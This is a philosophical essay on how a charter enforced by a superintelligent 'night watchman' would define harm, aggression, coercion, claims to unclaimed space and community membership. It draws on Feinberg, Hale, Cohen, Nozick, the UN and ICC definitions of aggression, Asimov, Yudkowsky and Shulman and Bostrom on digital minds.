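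The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who worked out one of the most detailed versions, held that a setback to someone's interests counts as harm for the purposes of criminal law only if it also wrongs them. *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* cites his account of wronging someone as indefensible conduct that violates their right. This shortens the list of indirect harms considerably. Deceiving smokers with a billboard may wrong them, but the growers do not wrong the commune just by being attractive to its young people. A charter that uses this definition must first say what rights people have, which is Raz's point again. Feinberg treated offence separately. He would let the law restrain some serious offence, depending on how intense it is and how easily people can avoid it, but he was very reluctant to let it punish conduct that offends people only because they know it is happening.

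### A practice the objectors never see

Suppose the growers hold contests in which copies fight to the death. The objectors think this is deeply wrong, but they live far away and will never see a contest. Assume for now that every fighter has freely agreed to take part.

Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on what the objectors' utility includes. If it includes only their own experiences, the contests don't lower it, except perhaps through distress at the news. If it also includes how they want the world to be, the contests lower it even if the objectors never hear of them, and they have a complaint if the default is a world without contests. de Villiers-Botha (2017), in *Harm*, doubts that a definition of harm can be neutral between theories of well-being, and this case supports that doubt. The formula also doesn't require using a person's own view of what is good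 for them. Beckers and colleagues suggest that when a parent refuses a child ice cream, one might use the parent's utility function. A charter could similarly measure every community's utility by its health and resources, which would remove the objectors' complaint without mentioning them in any clause.

There are good reasons to reject this complaint. A ban would restrict people who chose to take part, and other communities could make similar claims. The growers might hate the objectors' refusal to copy themselves, and a charter that counted both feelings would favour whoever felt more strongly. But when the enforcer ignores other-regarding preferences, it affects the communities unequally. The growers lose little because they mostly care about what happens on their own territory, while the objectors lose what may matter most to them. Whether it is arbitrary to ignore such preferences is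 a question about neutrality.

Now suppose the fighters never agreed. The growers might argue that they create these copies only for the contests, so without the contests the copies would not exist and could not be better off. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* describes a rescue in which Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a river. The rescue does no harm if the only alternative in the model is letting Betty drown, but it may do harm if Veronica could have pulled her out without injury. The growers could have created the copies without making them fight, and once the model includes that option, the contests harm the fighters on any ordinary default.

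Mill's exclusion of offence does not help the growers here, because the contests harm others. But the complaint is the fighters' to make, and they may have no way to make it. A charter could let outsiders report harm without treating them as its victims. The objectors would then get the involuntary contests stopped, although their own feelings would not count. This works only if the charter protects copies, which depends on how it defines membership.

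### Counting only harm that crosses a border

A charter could avoid such inquiries by counting only harm that one community does to another. This would keep an irresistible enforcer out of communities' internal affairs, which many people will find attractive. It would also favour any community whose practices harm its own members most, and especially the people who run it. The growers could hold involuntary contests, and the commune could punish members who keep private belongings. The enforcer would not recognise the victims' complaints, so their safety would depend on whether they could leave.

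The rule must also define "crossing". The growers' structures block light from reaching the commune's territory but send nothing into it. If harm requires something to physically enter, the commune has no complaint about its lost light but could complain about a stray radio signal. If any effect on a neighbour is enough, the rule is the Loose Principle again.

Alexander's ban on unwanted broadcasts, which he describes as a protection against "memetic contamination", does not require a community to prove damage. A community that rejects modern technology, for example, can keep out imported televisions just by refusing them. This is much broader protection than the Strict Principle gives, and it favours communities that want to be left alone over those that hope to persuade others.

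The objectors belong to both groups. They could use the ban to keep out pictures of the contests, and then they would be troubled only by knowing that the contests take place. But the growers could use the same ban to shut out the objectors' appeals. If the charter also ignored wishes about how other communities live, the objectors could neither complain about the voluntary contests nor try to talk the growers out of them.

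## What counts as aggression, and what pressure stays allowed

Even if the objectors can't complain about the growers' contests or argue against them, they could put pressure on the growers in other ways. They could attack the arenas or threaten to, stop trading with the growers until the contests end, or race them to unclaimed matter and leave them nowhere to expand. Any ban on aggression would cover the attack, and most would cover the threat. The boycott and the race involve no violence, though either might hurt the growers more than an attack.

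The simplest rule would ban force and threats of force and allow everything else. The libertarian non-aggression principle applies this rule to individuals, forbidding anyone to start using or threatening physical violence against other people or their property. Most of the difficulty is in defining "property".

### Force and ownership

In *Six Reasons Libertarians Should Reject the Non-Aggression Principle*, the philosopher Matt Zwolinski imagines that A is crossing an empty field when B jumps out from hiding and hits A. B looks like the aggressor, but if B owns the field and A had no permission to cross it, on the libertarian view A aggressed first. A libertarian could still call the blow out of proportion to the trespass, but could not decide who aggressed first without knowing who owns the field.

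The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale had applied the same idea to a whole economy in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923). He was answering an economist who held that a government protecting property merely stops non-owners from using force. Hale replied that the law also forbids them to handle the owner's things peacefully. He gave the example of a man who owns nothing. No law forbids the man to eat, but property law forbids him to eat any food unless its owner agrees. He can't grow food or make goods to sell without permission either, because other people own the land and the machines. So he works for an owner, and Hale concluded that property law had coerced him into it.

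Hale thought the pressure ran both ways, since workers can withhold their labour and customers their money. He also insisted that calling an act coercive did not mean condemning it. But if he was right, an enforcer that protects holdings is using force on behalf of owners. Suppose members of the commune walk onto the growers' land and carry off unguarded fuel, and the enforcer turns them back. Only the enforcer has used force. Whether it stopped an aggression or committed one depends on whether the fuel belonged to the growers or to everybody.

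The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen reached a similar conclusion by examining an argument common on the political right. Cohen, in *Freedom and Money*, sets it out in three steps:

1. Other people's interference reduces a person's freedom, but a lack of means does not.
2. To lack money is to lack means, and not to be exposed to interference.
3. So poverty does not reduce freedom.

Cohen does not dispute the first step, but he rejects the second. Staff will interfere with a passenger who boards a train without a ticket, and buying a ticket removes that interference. In a passage from *Cohen on money* (2006), he calls a distribution of property "a distribution of rights of interference".

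Nozick and the economist Murray Rothbard, probably the two best-known libertarian theorists, answered this kind of argument by settling ownership first. They held that people own themselves, can acquire unowned things by taking them in the right way, and can pass those things on by gift or trade. Aggression then means invading what someone rightfully holds, so an owner who keeps a hungry man off his farm isn't the aggressor. Rothbard also wanted to reserve the word "coercion" for physical violence. In an essay published by the Mises Institute, he complained that the economist Friedrich Hayek used the word so broadly that it covered a nagging spouse, even though the other partner is free to leave.

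This reply is coherent and would give an enforcer definite answers, but it moves the argument to the theory of property. Zwolinski (2016), in *The Libertarian Nonaggression Principle*, argues that a principle of this kind protects property rights and does not prohibit aggression as such. He does not want to abandon it entirely. According to Smith, in *Defending the Non-Aggression Principle*, he objects to treating it as the only test of justice and as one without exceptions. A charter gives a further reason for caution, because the communities disagree about property itself. The commune thinks that nobody can rightfully own fuel, so builders who adopted Rothbard's theory would be writing the growers' view of ownership into the word "aggression". If they adopted the commune's theory, they would be writing in the commune's view instead.

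Some of Zwolinski's other objections may matter more for an enforcer than for a human court, which can overlook trivial cases. If the principle allows no exceptions, it forbids all pollution, including smoke from a fireplace. It also has no way to grade risks. Zwolinski borrows an example from the economist David Friedman, in which someone loads one bullet into a six-shot revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at another person and pulls the trigger. Either every risk of harm is aggression, which would ground the growers' spacecraft, or a risk becomes aggression only when somebody gets hurt.

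Hale's definition has the opposite fault of being too broad to pick out what to forbid. In *Are Markets Coercive?*, a summary of his own 2026 paper, Zwolinski points out that Hale's reasoning applies to bodies as well as to land, so someone who refuses to donate a kidney would be coercing the dying patient who needs it. Zwolinski now accepts that property coerces people in a descriptive sense, but he thinks some of this coercion matters more than the rest. He worries about company towns, where one employer controls nearly all the work, but usually not about competitive markets with a decent safety net.

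That seems the most promising approach for a charter, although it leaves the enforcer to judge matters of degree. A commune that buys all its energy from the growers looks like a company town and one with three suppliers doesn't, but the enforcer would still have to decide how to treat a commune with two.

### Threats and offers

Most charters would ban threats as well as attacks, and would allow offers. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* defines a threat as a proposal to make people worse off if they refuse, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they accept. Both definitions need a baseline for comparison, like the default in definitions of harm.

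In a 1969 article that still shapes the debate, Nozick distinguished two baselines for telling threats from offers. The statistical baseline is what would normally happen, and the moral baseline is what morality requires. They usually agree, as when a robber demands money or a life, which is a threat on both because people do not normally shoot strangers and should not. In Nozick's example of a conflict, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning promises to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary morning, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat the slave. Nozick thought that one should use the baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat, since the slave would rather not be beaten at all. Critics objected to letting so much depend on the recipient's preferences.

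Suppose the growers have sold energy to the commune for 50 years, and now say they will stop unless the commune also sells them some land. On a statistical baseline this is a threat, because the energy normally arrives. On a moral baseline, whether it is a threat depends on whether the growers owe the commune energy, and the two communities will disagree about that. The statistical baseline avoids the moral question, but under it a community that had never sold its neighbour anything could make the same proposal without it counting as a threat. Communities might then hesitate to help each other, for fear that the help would become a duty.

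Hale noticed the problem decades before Nozick. In his example, a driver offers to take care not to hit a pedestrian on the road if the pedestrian pays him a thousand dollars. Although this is worded as an offer of help, Hale thought most people would call it a threat, because drivers already have a duty to take care. But if coercion means demanding something in return for not breaking a legal duty, then every legal system forbids all private coercion by definition, however harsh the bargains it permits. If the duty is a moral one, the reasoning is circular, since people call the pressure coercive because they condemn it and then condemn it as coercive.

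Some philosophers accept the moral version. Alan Wertheimer, the best known of them, held that a proposal coerces people only if carrying it out would wrong them and they are entitled to give in. A threat to trample someone's flowers, for example, does not entitle that person to kill. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer thought that several baselines were useful and that the choice depended on what was at issue. A philosopher or a judge can make that choice for the one case being considered, but the builders of an enforcer would have to give it a method of choosing for cases nobody has thought of yet.

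Others define coercion without moral terms, and some of them conclude that offers can coerce too. David Zimmerman thought an offer coerces when the person making it has also blocked a better option, for instance by offering a poorly paid job while preventing the worker from looking elsewhere. His test would help a commune if the growers had blocked its light and then offered to supply it with energy. Joel Feinberg thought an offer could coerce even if the person making it hadn't caused the problem. In his example, a millionaire who did nothing to cause a child's illness will pay for the life-saving treatment only if the mother has sex with him. If a charter followed Feinberg, a community that was the only one able to help could commit an offence by demanding too much in return.

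A ban on coercion in this non-moral sense would also cover the enforcer. On such views, a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces a robber just as a robber coerces a victim. The night watchman's warning to Russia is the same kind of threat. So the builders would have to exempt the enforcer, or define coercion by rights and list those rights first.

### How the definition moves a bargain

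Definitions of aggression matter even if nobody ever attacks anyone, because they affect what each side can expect if talks fail. Suppose the growers and the commune can produce a joint gain *S* by working together. Their fallbacks, which are what they get without a deal, are *d*₁ for the growers and *d*₂ for the commune. If each side keeps its fallback and they split the rest equally, then

growers' share = *d*₁ + (*S* − *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2 = *S*/2 + (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2

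The growers receive half the gain plus half the difference between the fallbacks, and the commune gets the rest. This is close to a formula for Hale's view that people's incomes depend on their relative power to coerce and to resist.

Let *S* be 100. If the growers may cut off the commune's energy, their fallback is 40 and the commune's is 10. If cutting it off counts as aggression, they have to keep the energy flowing even without a deal, so their fallback drops to 30 and the commune's rises to 40. For comparison, suppose that before the charter the growers could have won a war that left them with 50 and the commune with nothing.

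| Rule | Growers' fallback | Commune's fallback | Growers' share | Commune's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War possible | 50 | 0 | 75 | 25 |
| War banned, cut-off allowed | 40 | 10 | 65 | 35 |
| Cut-off counts as aggression | 30 | 40 | 45 | 55 |

In all three cases the communities make a deal, so there is no war and the energy keeps flowing. An observer looking only for acts of aggression would see no difference between the cases. But the ban on war moves 10 units to the commune, and the decision about energy moves another 20.

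A reader of Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* commented on what becomes the last resort once war is banned, and the table puts numbers on that point. The reader suggested using present property rights for the Earth. That suggestion fits both the second and third rows, because it leaves open whether the owner of a power station may cut off a neighbour's electricity.

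The reader also warned that a power might refuse the scheme because of its fallback. The growers would lose 30 units by accepting the third row instead of keeping the option of war, so they would agree only if the charter made cooperation more productive. The joint gain would have to rise from 100 to 160 to bring their share back to 75. This may be plausible if the alternative is an arms race, but the growers could also just insist on a narrow definition of aggression before they sign.

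The equal split is an assumption, and real bargainers may differ in patience or have other partners. Other partners could matter as much as the definition. If the objectors also sold energy, a cut-off might leave the commune with 30 instead of 10, and the growers' share would then be 55 under the same law.

According to *Hayek's Conception of Freedom*, Hayek held that a supplier's conditions are coercion only if the service is crucial to the customer's existence or to "the preservation of what I most value". A charter could adopt the first part of that test fairly easily, but the second depends on what each community values most, and communities would have an incentive to exaggerate how much a service matters to them.

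### What states agreed to call aggression

Governments have argued for most of the past century about whether economic pressure counts as aggression. At the conference that drafted the United Nations Charter in 1945, Brazil proposed extending the ban on force to economic measures, and the other delegations voted it down. In the early 1950s Bolivia and the Soviet Union each proposed a definition of aggression that included economic pressure. By 1969 the main drafts, including a new Soviet one and one from the United States and five allies, concentrated on armed force.

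The UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression*, adopted without a vote in 1974, covers only armed force. It includes a blockade of another country's ports or coasts by armed forces, but not an embargo. So a state commits aggression if its navy turns back oil tankers, but not if it refuses to fill them, even if the importer runs out of oil either way. The wording treats all states alike but suits those that can do without their neighbours' exports. Wilmshurst writes in *Definition of Aggression* that the UN definition has scarcely ever served its main purpose of guiding the Security Council.

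The treaty that created the International Criminal Court listed aggression as a crime in 1998 but left the definition for later. The treaty's members agreed on one in Kampala in 2010, building on the 1974 text. Plachta (2025), in *ICC Assembly of States Parties Fails to Amend the Rome Statute*, summarises it as holding individuals responsible for planning, preparing, initiating or executing a "manifest" act of aggression. The word "manifest" leaves out doubtful cases. According to the Nuremberg Academy, the members also delayed the court's jurisdiction over the crime until at least 2017 and made it depend on 30 ratifications and a further vote. That jurisdiction began in July 2018.

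The Kampala compromise gave the court less power over aggression than over genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Unless the Security Council refers a case, the court cannot try nationals of a country outside the treaty for aggression, even if that country invades a member. The United States, Russia and China are outside the treaty, but the rule does not mention them, so it resembles a hidden bias. The veto is an explicit privilege, because it lets five named countries block a referral.

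In April 2025 Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu proposed an amendment to close this gap. It would let the court hear a case if either the country where the aggression took place or the home country of the accused had accepted its jurisdiction. The court's members met in New York that July to consider it. According to the Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Bridging the Jurisdictional Gap*, a majority supported a Liechtenstein draft along these lines. Ukraine and the Democratic Republic of the Congo described their experience as victims of aggression. France, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and New Zealand led the opposition, arguing that members had reached no consensus and needed more time. The United States, attending as an observer, threatened the court with diplomatic, political and legal action unless it dropped its cases against Americans and Israelis.

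The members postponed the decision. In *The review of the amendments on the crime of aggression* (2025), they committed to the aim of strengthening the court's jurisdiction, and scheduled a stocktaking meeting for 2027 and another special session for 2029. By the time of the 2025 review, 49 of the 125 members had ratified the Kampala amendments, and the court had opened no investigations into aggression.

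States agreed on wording that almost nobody enforced. Nobody reopened it in 2025, but states disagreed over a proposal to apply it to more people. This history may therefore not show that states, given enough time, could agree on a definition that would be enforced. An enforcer would apply its definition to everyone from the first day, so states would probably fight much harder over what it included. They might also leave out economic pressure again, because the states with the most economic power would have the most to lose.

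### Extortion and Taiwan

Neyman wants the night watchman to prevent underhanded negotiating tactics as well as armed force. He gives the example of the United States threatening to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. Another reader objected that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, because they use leverage over the other side.

The bargaining formula offers one way to separate aggression from allowed pressure. Suppose that cutting off the commune's energy would also damage the growers' own plant, taking the growers from 30 to 20 and the commune from 40 to 10. The growers would never do this for its own sake. But if the commune believes they will, the fallbacks become 20 and 10, and the growers get 55 instead of 45. In this model, a believable threat benefits the side that makes it whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more. An enforcer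 could forbid threats to do things that the threatening party would not otherwise want to do. The drawings of Muhammad would then count as extortion, because the United States would presumably have no other reason to make them.

Hale discussed a distinction of this kind, between people who plan an act only to extract payment and people who plan it for their own benefit. He doubted that it could support a definition of coercion. A superintelligent enforcer could probably judge motives better than a court can. Even so, the test would permit the cut-off in the second row of the table, because the growers are better off keeping the energy in that case. It would also reward them for finding a use for the energy before the talks begin.

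The objectors are in a more awkward position. Suppose the growers say they will hold contests unless the objectors pay them. If the growers have never wanted contests, this is extortion. But if they have held contests for years and enjoy them, they may only be offering to give something up. The *Notes to Coercion* describe a theorist who would call even this coercive, in an example where Jones disapproves of Smith's television watching and Smith offers to change the habit for a fee.

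A charter that took this position would protect the objectors from paying, but it might also stop them from ending the contests. If the contests are worth 10 units to the growers and the objectors would pay 30 to end them, a price of 20 would leave each side 10 better off. The ban would prevent that sale, so the contests would continue. But if the charter allows such sales, any community that takes up an offensive custom before the record date can offer to give it up for a price.

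Neyman's possible exception for Taiwan raises the question of who can be a victim of aggression. The founders could reach much the same result without naming anyone. If the charter forbids invading a "state" and defines a state as a member of the United Nations, Taiwan has no protection. A third reader asked what the night watchman would do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. This would be an armed intrusion if Taiwan is a state, but law enforcement if it is part of China, and Neyman leaves ordinary crime to governments. The 1974 definition leaves Taiwan's status open by using "state" without prejudice to recognition or UN membership, but an enforcer would have to settle it to decide whether to stop the police.

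An exemption for China's claim to Taiwan would weaken Taiwan even if China never used it, because Taiwan could expect a worse outcome whenever negotiations with Beijing failed. Full protection would strengthen Taiwan's position and in practice end China's claim without anyone deciding whether it was valid. A general ban on changing borders by force also protects whoever holds a territory on the date the charter uses to fix borders, including anyone who seized it the week before. The founders could choose an earlier date to discourage last-minute conquests, but then they would have to decide which older conquests to reverse.

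### First arrival at unclaimed matter

Space has no borders to preserve yet. Neyman wants the night watchman to block premature claims there. For example, if Singapore sent probes to settle the part of the universe it claimed, the night watchman would stop them. Under the simple rule about force, this makes the night watchman the aggressor, because the probes have not touched anyone. Neyman's clause makes sense only if taking unclaimed matter can wrong people who have not arrived yet.

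The English philosopher John Locke thought that people could come to own unowned things by working on them, at least where they left "enough, and as good" for others. Nozick noticed that a strict version of this condition, known as Locke's proviso, forbids every claim when supplies are limited. Whoever takes the last good piece wrongs the next person by leaving nothing. Whoever took the piece before that left nothing that could be taken without wronging someone, so that claim was wrong too, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier claim back to the first. Nozick therefore adopted a weaker version, which allows a claim if it leaves others no worse off than if the thing had stayed open for everyone to use.

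Suppose an unclaimed region could yield 300 units a year if somebody developed it. Without owners, nobody would invest in it, and each community would gather 20 units a year. The growers arrive first, claim everything and develop it. They pay the commune and the objectors 20 units each and keep 260. On Nozick's version, the growers have wronged nobody, because the other two communities get as much as they would have without owners.

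In *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, Cohen (1986) attacked this argument from first appropriation to very unequal holdings. He objected that Nozick's proviso tests an appropriation against only one alternative. If the growers had not claimed the region, the commune might have done so and managed it just as well. Or all three communities might have owned it jointly from the start. The growers would then have needed the others' consent to develop it, and with equal fallbacks an equal split would give each community 100 units a year. The growers' claim leaves each of the others 80 units a year worse off than under that split. Joint ownership has a weakness too, since any owner could hold up development for everyone by refusing consent.

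The philosopher Jan Narveson rejected the proviso altogether, arguing roughly that the first taker doesn't interfere with latecomers, who were not using the thing. Cohen (1998), in *Once more into the breach of self-ownership*, replied that there is no suitable way, conceptual or moral, to separate interference from prevention. Interference in the narrow sense means interrupting what people are already doing, while prevention also includes stopping them before they start. The growers' claim would interrupt nobody, but it would prevent everybody else from ever using the region. If the enforcer guarded the claim, no later generation could undo it.

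One of Neyman's readers thought that limits on space claims were unnecessary because the world ignores absurd ones. If Britain had acquired the Milky Way by treaty in 1700, other countries would ignore the claim today. Spain and Portugal divided the newly discovered lands between them in the Treaty of Tordesillas. They often renegotiated it, and almost everyone else ignored it. But other countries could ignore the treaty because Spain and Portugal were not strong enough to enforce it, so these examples count against the reader's conclusion if an enforcer protects property.

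Waiting also wastes energy, because unclaimed stars burn their fuel whether or not anybody collects the light. The growers would lose most from a long delay because they need new matter most. Neyman has no detailed schedule for opening space to claims. If the enforcer opens a region on a fixed date to whoever gets there first, the growers will have their ships waiting at the edge. If it gives each community an equal lot, a community can split in two to get two lots. If it divides the region by population, the growers can copy themselves before the count.

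## Who counts as a member of a community

Dividing a region by population means counting people, and somebody has to decide whom the count includes. Many other clauses in the charter need a similar decision, because a word such as "member" or "citizen" can settle at least four things:

- whose harm counts, meaning whom the enforcer protects
- whose agreement binds the community, meaning who signs, votes and gives permission
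- who may leave
- who receives a share of whatever the charter divides

Ordinary law does not use one definition for all of these. A tourist in France has the protection of the police but no vote, and a French child can own a house but can't vote either. A short charter might well use a single definition throughout, as Dalrymple's one-sentence charter does with "citizen". Three simple definitions would work out as follows:

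| A member is | Whose harm counts | Whose agreement binds | Who may leave | Who receives a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any mind that can suffer harm | Protects everyone who needs it | Gives votes to newborns, and to copies made for an election | Frees everyone, though some can't choose for themselves | Rewards copying |
| Anyone alive on the record date | Leaves later people unprotected | Lets the founding generation bind everyone after it | Traps later people | Removes the reward for copying, but gives later people nothing |
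| Anyone on the community's own list | Lets a community strike off its victims | Suits communities that run their own affairs | Lets a community hold people it never listed | Lets a community pad or prune the list |

Each definition works fairly well for one purpose and badly for another, so the builders probably need more than one. They have to choose the definitions together, because if shares are frozen but votes follow the current headcount, a community with enough copies can vote to unfreeze the shares.

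### The Solarian accent

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov invented a First Law of Robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In his 1985 novel *Robots and Empire*, as summarised on Fandom, the inhabitants of the planet Solaria have disappeared and left their robots behind. When a visiting captain tries to question the robot in charge of an estate, it attacks him. His companions work out that it recognises people as human only if they speak with a Solarian accent.

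The First Law is unchanged and the robot has not broken it, but the definition of "human" excludes nearly everyone the law was meant to protect. The definition also endangers the Solarians themselves, since the captain realises that a robot might attack any of them whose accent slipped. An accent is easy to check, but it is a poor guide to who deserves protection.

A charter could go wrong in the same way without ill will. Builders who had never met a copied mind might define a person as a living human being, which would leave the growers' fighting copies unprotected. Leaving the definition to the enforcer carries a different risk. In another of Asimov's stories, two robots reason that biology is irrelevant to being human and conclude that they are the only true humans alive.

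Separating the roles makes it easier to include minds that may not be able to suffer. If the enforcer protects a mind that can't suffer, some community has to give up a harmless practice, but failing to protect one that can may result in Yudkowsky's hell polis. So there is a good case for counting doubtful minds when deciding whom to protect from harm, provided that this does not automatically give each of them a vote and a share of the region.

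### Six billion shares of the Solar System

In Yudkowsky's one-time division of the Solar System, a superintelligence would let every living person either upload, moving their mind onto a computer, and take a six-billionth share of the Solar System, or stay on Earth, perhaps only while they thought about it. Existing wealth would make no difference, because such an AI "doesn't care how many green pieces of paper you own". Each share would have a mass of about 3 × 10²⁰ kilograms, roughly a third of the dwarf planet Ceres, though nearly all of it would be part of the Sun.

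Yudkowsky thought it would be fair for those who stayed on Earth to keep all of it if their share of humanity was at least as large as the Earth's share of the Solar System's mass. That share is about three in a million, so 18,000 people would be enough. Leaving out the Sun, on the ground that nobody can use it as building material, raises the number to about 13 million. Including the Sun would therefore strongly favour a small community that cared about the Earth and had no interest in distant matter, even though "the mass of the Solar System" seems like a neutral phrase.

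Yudkowsky called the minimum share for each new citizen a "Minimum Living Space", which could consist of matter, energy or computing power. He suggested that the share might be large enough for the newcomer to run at full speed as a transhuman, a mind beyond the human range, and to keep forming new memories. It might have to last until the universe collapsed, or only until mining probes returned from Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system.

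If a mind uses the same resources every year, a minimum that lasts ten billion years is a billion times larger than one that lasts ten. The growers would prefer the ten-year period because they could support more copies, but the copies might have nothing left when it ended. Whoever sets the minimum therefore limits how many growers there can be. In the earlier example, a minimum of 60 units per million members stopped the growers at 1.67 million, but a minimum of 0.1 units per million would let them reach a billion.

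This rule causes a different problem for the commune, which was founded to avoid private ownership. If the minimum becomes the newcomer's own property, every child born in the commune is a private owner from birth. The charter could let the commune hold the minimum in trust, but then the child would have only as much security as the commune chose to give.

Yudkowsky offered these ideas to show that the problem of people copying themselves into poverty can be solved, not as a finished plan. He added that computing power might be so plentiful that nobody could copy themselves fast enough to exhaust it.

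### Ten rounds of copying

If the charter sets no minimum, it still has to say whether shares follow the headcount on the record date or the current one. Suppose the region holds 300 units and each community starts with one million members. The growers then double their numbers ten times by copying, while the others stay as they are. If shares follow the current headcount, this happens:

| Doublings | Growers (millions) | Growers' share of the region | Units per million people, in every community |
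|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 33.3% | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 75 |
| 2 | 4 | 66.7% | 50 |
| 5 | 32 | 94.1% | 8.8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99.8% | 0.29 |

By the end the growers hold 1,024 of 1,026 parts, and the commune and the objectors hold one part each. No individual grower is rich, because everyone in the region is now equally poor, but at every step the growers gain as a community and the other two lose. The commune and the objectors could each keep a third by copying themselves too, but this would make everybody poorer still, and the objectors can't do it if they think that copying a mind is wrong.

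Freezing the headcount at the record date removes the incentive. Each community holds a third permanently, so when the growers expand, only their own members get less. After ten doublings they have about 0.098 units per million, a third of what they would have if shares followed the current headcount. The commune still has 100 units per million, so each of its members has 1,024 times as much as a copy. A rule meant to discourage the growers from copying therefore leaves the copies with less, although they did not ask anyone to create them.

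Under a minimum living space, nobody is created without enough to live on, so there are fewer later people, and none is as poor as the growers' copies under a frozen headcount. But a newcomer may get only the minimum, while people who were alive at the division keep everything they have not given away. Anyone who thinks it good to create many people with modest lives will see this limit on numbers as a loss.

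### Digital minds and their claims

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider the same difficulty for whole societies. Digital minds can be copied quickly wherever there is hardware to run them, so their population could grow as much in a small part of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. Suppose a state pays everyone a basic income, and digital minds are as entitled to it as humans. As the population grew, an equal payment would fall below what a human needs to survive. If the state instead spent its money where it would sustain the most life, it would support a digital mind for a year rather than a human for a day. If each person had one vote, the digital majority would also control the payments and the property system.

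Shulman and Bostrom ask what people would do if humans could reproduce the way digital minds can. If anyone could pour garden debris into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, most societies would probably restrict this. They might require parents to post a bond large enough to support each child, which resembles Yudkowsky's minimum, or issue permits up to a quota. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make them share their vote with their duplicates. Shulman and Bostrom argue that rules acceptable for humans with such powers may also be acceptable for digital minds.

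Under vote-sharing, a grower with 1,023 copies has 1/1,024 of a vote, as does each copy, so the growers as a whole keep a third of the votes. But suppose the commune's children each receive a full vote, as children ordinarily do when they grow up. If the commune doubles through ordinary births every 30 years, after 300 years it will have 1,024 million members with a full vote each. The growers would have multiplied by the same factor in less time without gaining any votes.

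That difference is hard to reconcile with the principle, which Shulman and Bostrom endorse as a useful test, that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status however they came into existence. A charter could satisfy the principle by making parents share their votes too, though few parents would like that. Or it could limit how fast any community's voting roll may grow. The limit would apply to every community, but for the first few centuries it would restrict only the fast-growing ones.

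Shulman and Bostrom are more hopeful about dividing resources. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to digital minds that turn resources into well-being very efficiently, and giving those minds 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. The third option is nearly the best possible for someone who wants the greatest total well-being. It may also be at least 90 per cent as good for humans as having everything, because with advanced technology even a tiny share of resources would be enormous.

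After ten doublings the commune would have nearly 0.1 per cent of the region, almost ten times the fraction that all humans get in this compromise. That share would still ruin the commune if there were only 300 units to divide. If the region were a galaxy, the commune might hardly notice, but the objectors would, because they care about what happens in the other 99.8 per cent.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that Shulman and Bostrom define their efficient beings as individuals who get more well-being from resources than any human, but then give fast copying as one way for such beings to arise. Copying makes a group larger without strengthening any single member's claim. A copied grower doesn't need light more urgently than a commune member does. Concluding that the growers should get nearly all the light also requires assuming that claims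 add up across people, which many moral theories deny or limit.

Members may also be hard to count. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. They expect that some digital minds could think thousands of times faster than humans, so one might live through a thousand years while a neighbour lives through one, yet a headcount would count them equally. Owners might also delete minds and replace them with newer versions so often that the total would change from hour to hour. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, a reply to a later paper by the same pair, objects that their proposals adapt the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world in which the Declaration's basic categories won't survive. If that is right, "one million members" may have no clear meaning for the growers even on the founding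 day.

### Who keeps the list

Even with a good definition, either the community or the enforcer has to decide whether each person meets it. The U.S. Supreme Court faced a human version of this choice in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978). Santa Clara Pueblo, an Indian tribe in New Mexico, then had about 1,200 members on its reservation. Under a 1939 tribal ordinance, the children of a man who married outside the tribe were members, but the children of a woman who did so were not. The ordinance also ruled out naturalisation, so an outside husband could not solve the problem by joining the tribe.

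Julia Martinez, a member of the tribe, married a Navajo man in 1941. Their children grew up on the reservation. The trial court found that her daughter Audrey and others like her spoke the Tewa language, took part in the tribe's life and were, for all practical purposes, culturally Santa Claran. Yet under the tribe's definition of membership, they could not vote in tribal elections or hold secular office. They also had no right to stay on the reservation after their mother died, or to inherit her home or her interest in the communal land.

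The mother and daughter sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which requires tribes to give everyone in their jurisdiction the equal protection of tribal law. The trial judge sided with the tribe, warning that overriding its membership decisions would "destroy cultural identity under the guise of saving it". The appeals court reversed the ruling, saying that the ordinance was fairly recent and did a poor job of identifying the people who were emotionally and culturally Santa Claran.

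The Supreme Court ruled for the tribe without deciding whether the ordinance was fair. It held that the tribe was immune from the suit, and that Congress had let federal courts enforce the Act only when a tribe detained someone, so other complaints had to go to tribal institutions. The court also described a tribe's right to define its membership as central to its existence as an independent political community.

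Justice Byron White, the only dissenter, did not believe Congress wanted to leave these rights to the authorities accused of violating them. In Santa Clara, the same council made the laws and judged the complaints. Wilson (2022) writes in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* that the ruling "essentially gutted" the Act. Feminist writers have disagreed about the ruling. Skenandore (2002) surveys the equal-rights objection in *Revisiting Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* but sides with the tribe, because she thinks control over membership is important to keeping a culture alive.

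*Santa Clara Pueblo votes to change membership rule* (2012) reports that the tribe's members voted overwhelmingly for a new policy. The vote can be taken as evidence that a community can correct its own rules without an outside court, but it came 73 years after the ordinance, and the people whom the ordinance excluded presumably had no vote.

A charter that let each community keep its own list of members would carry further risks, because the list affects what members receive. A community that divides common land among its members has some reason to keep the list short, while one whose share of the region depends on its headcount has a reason to make it long. The growers could list a billion copies when the enforcer divides the region, then refuse those copies a share of what the community receives. The charter could prevent this by requiring a community to provide for everyone it counts.

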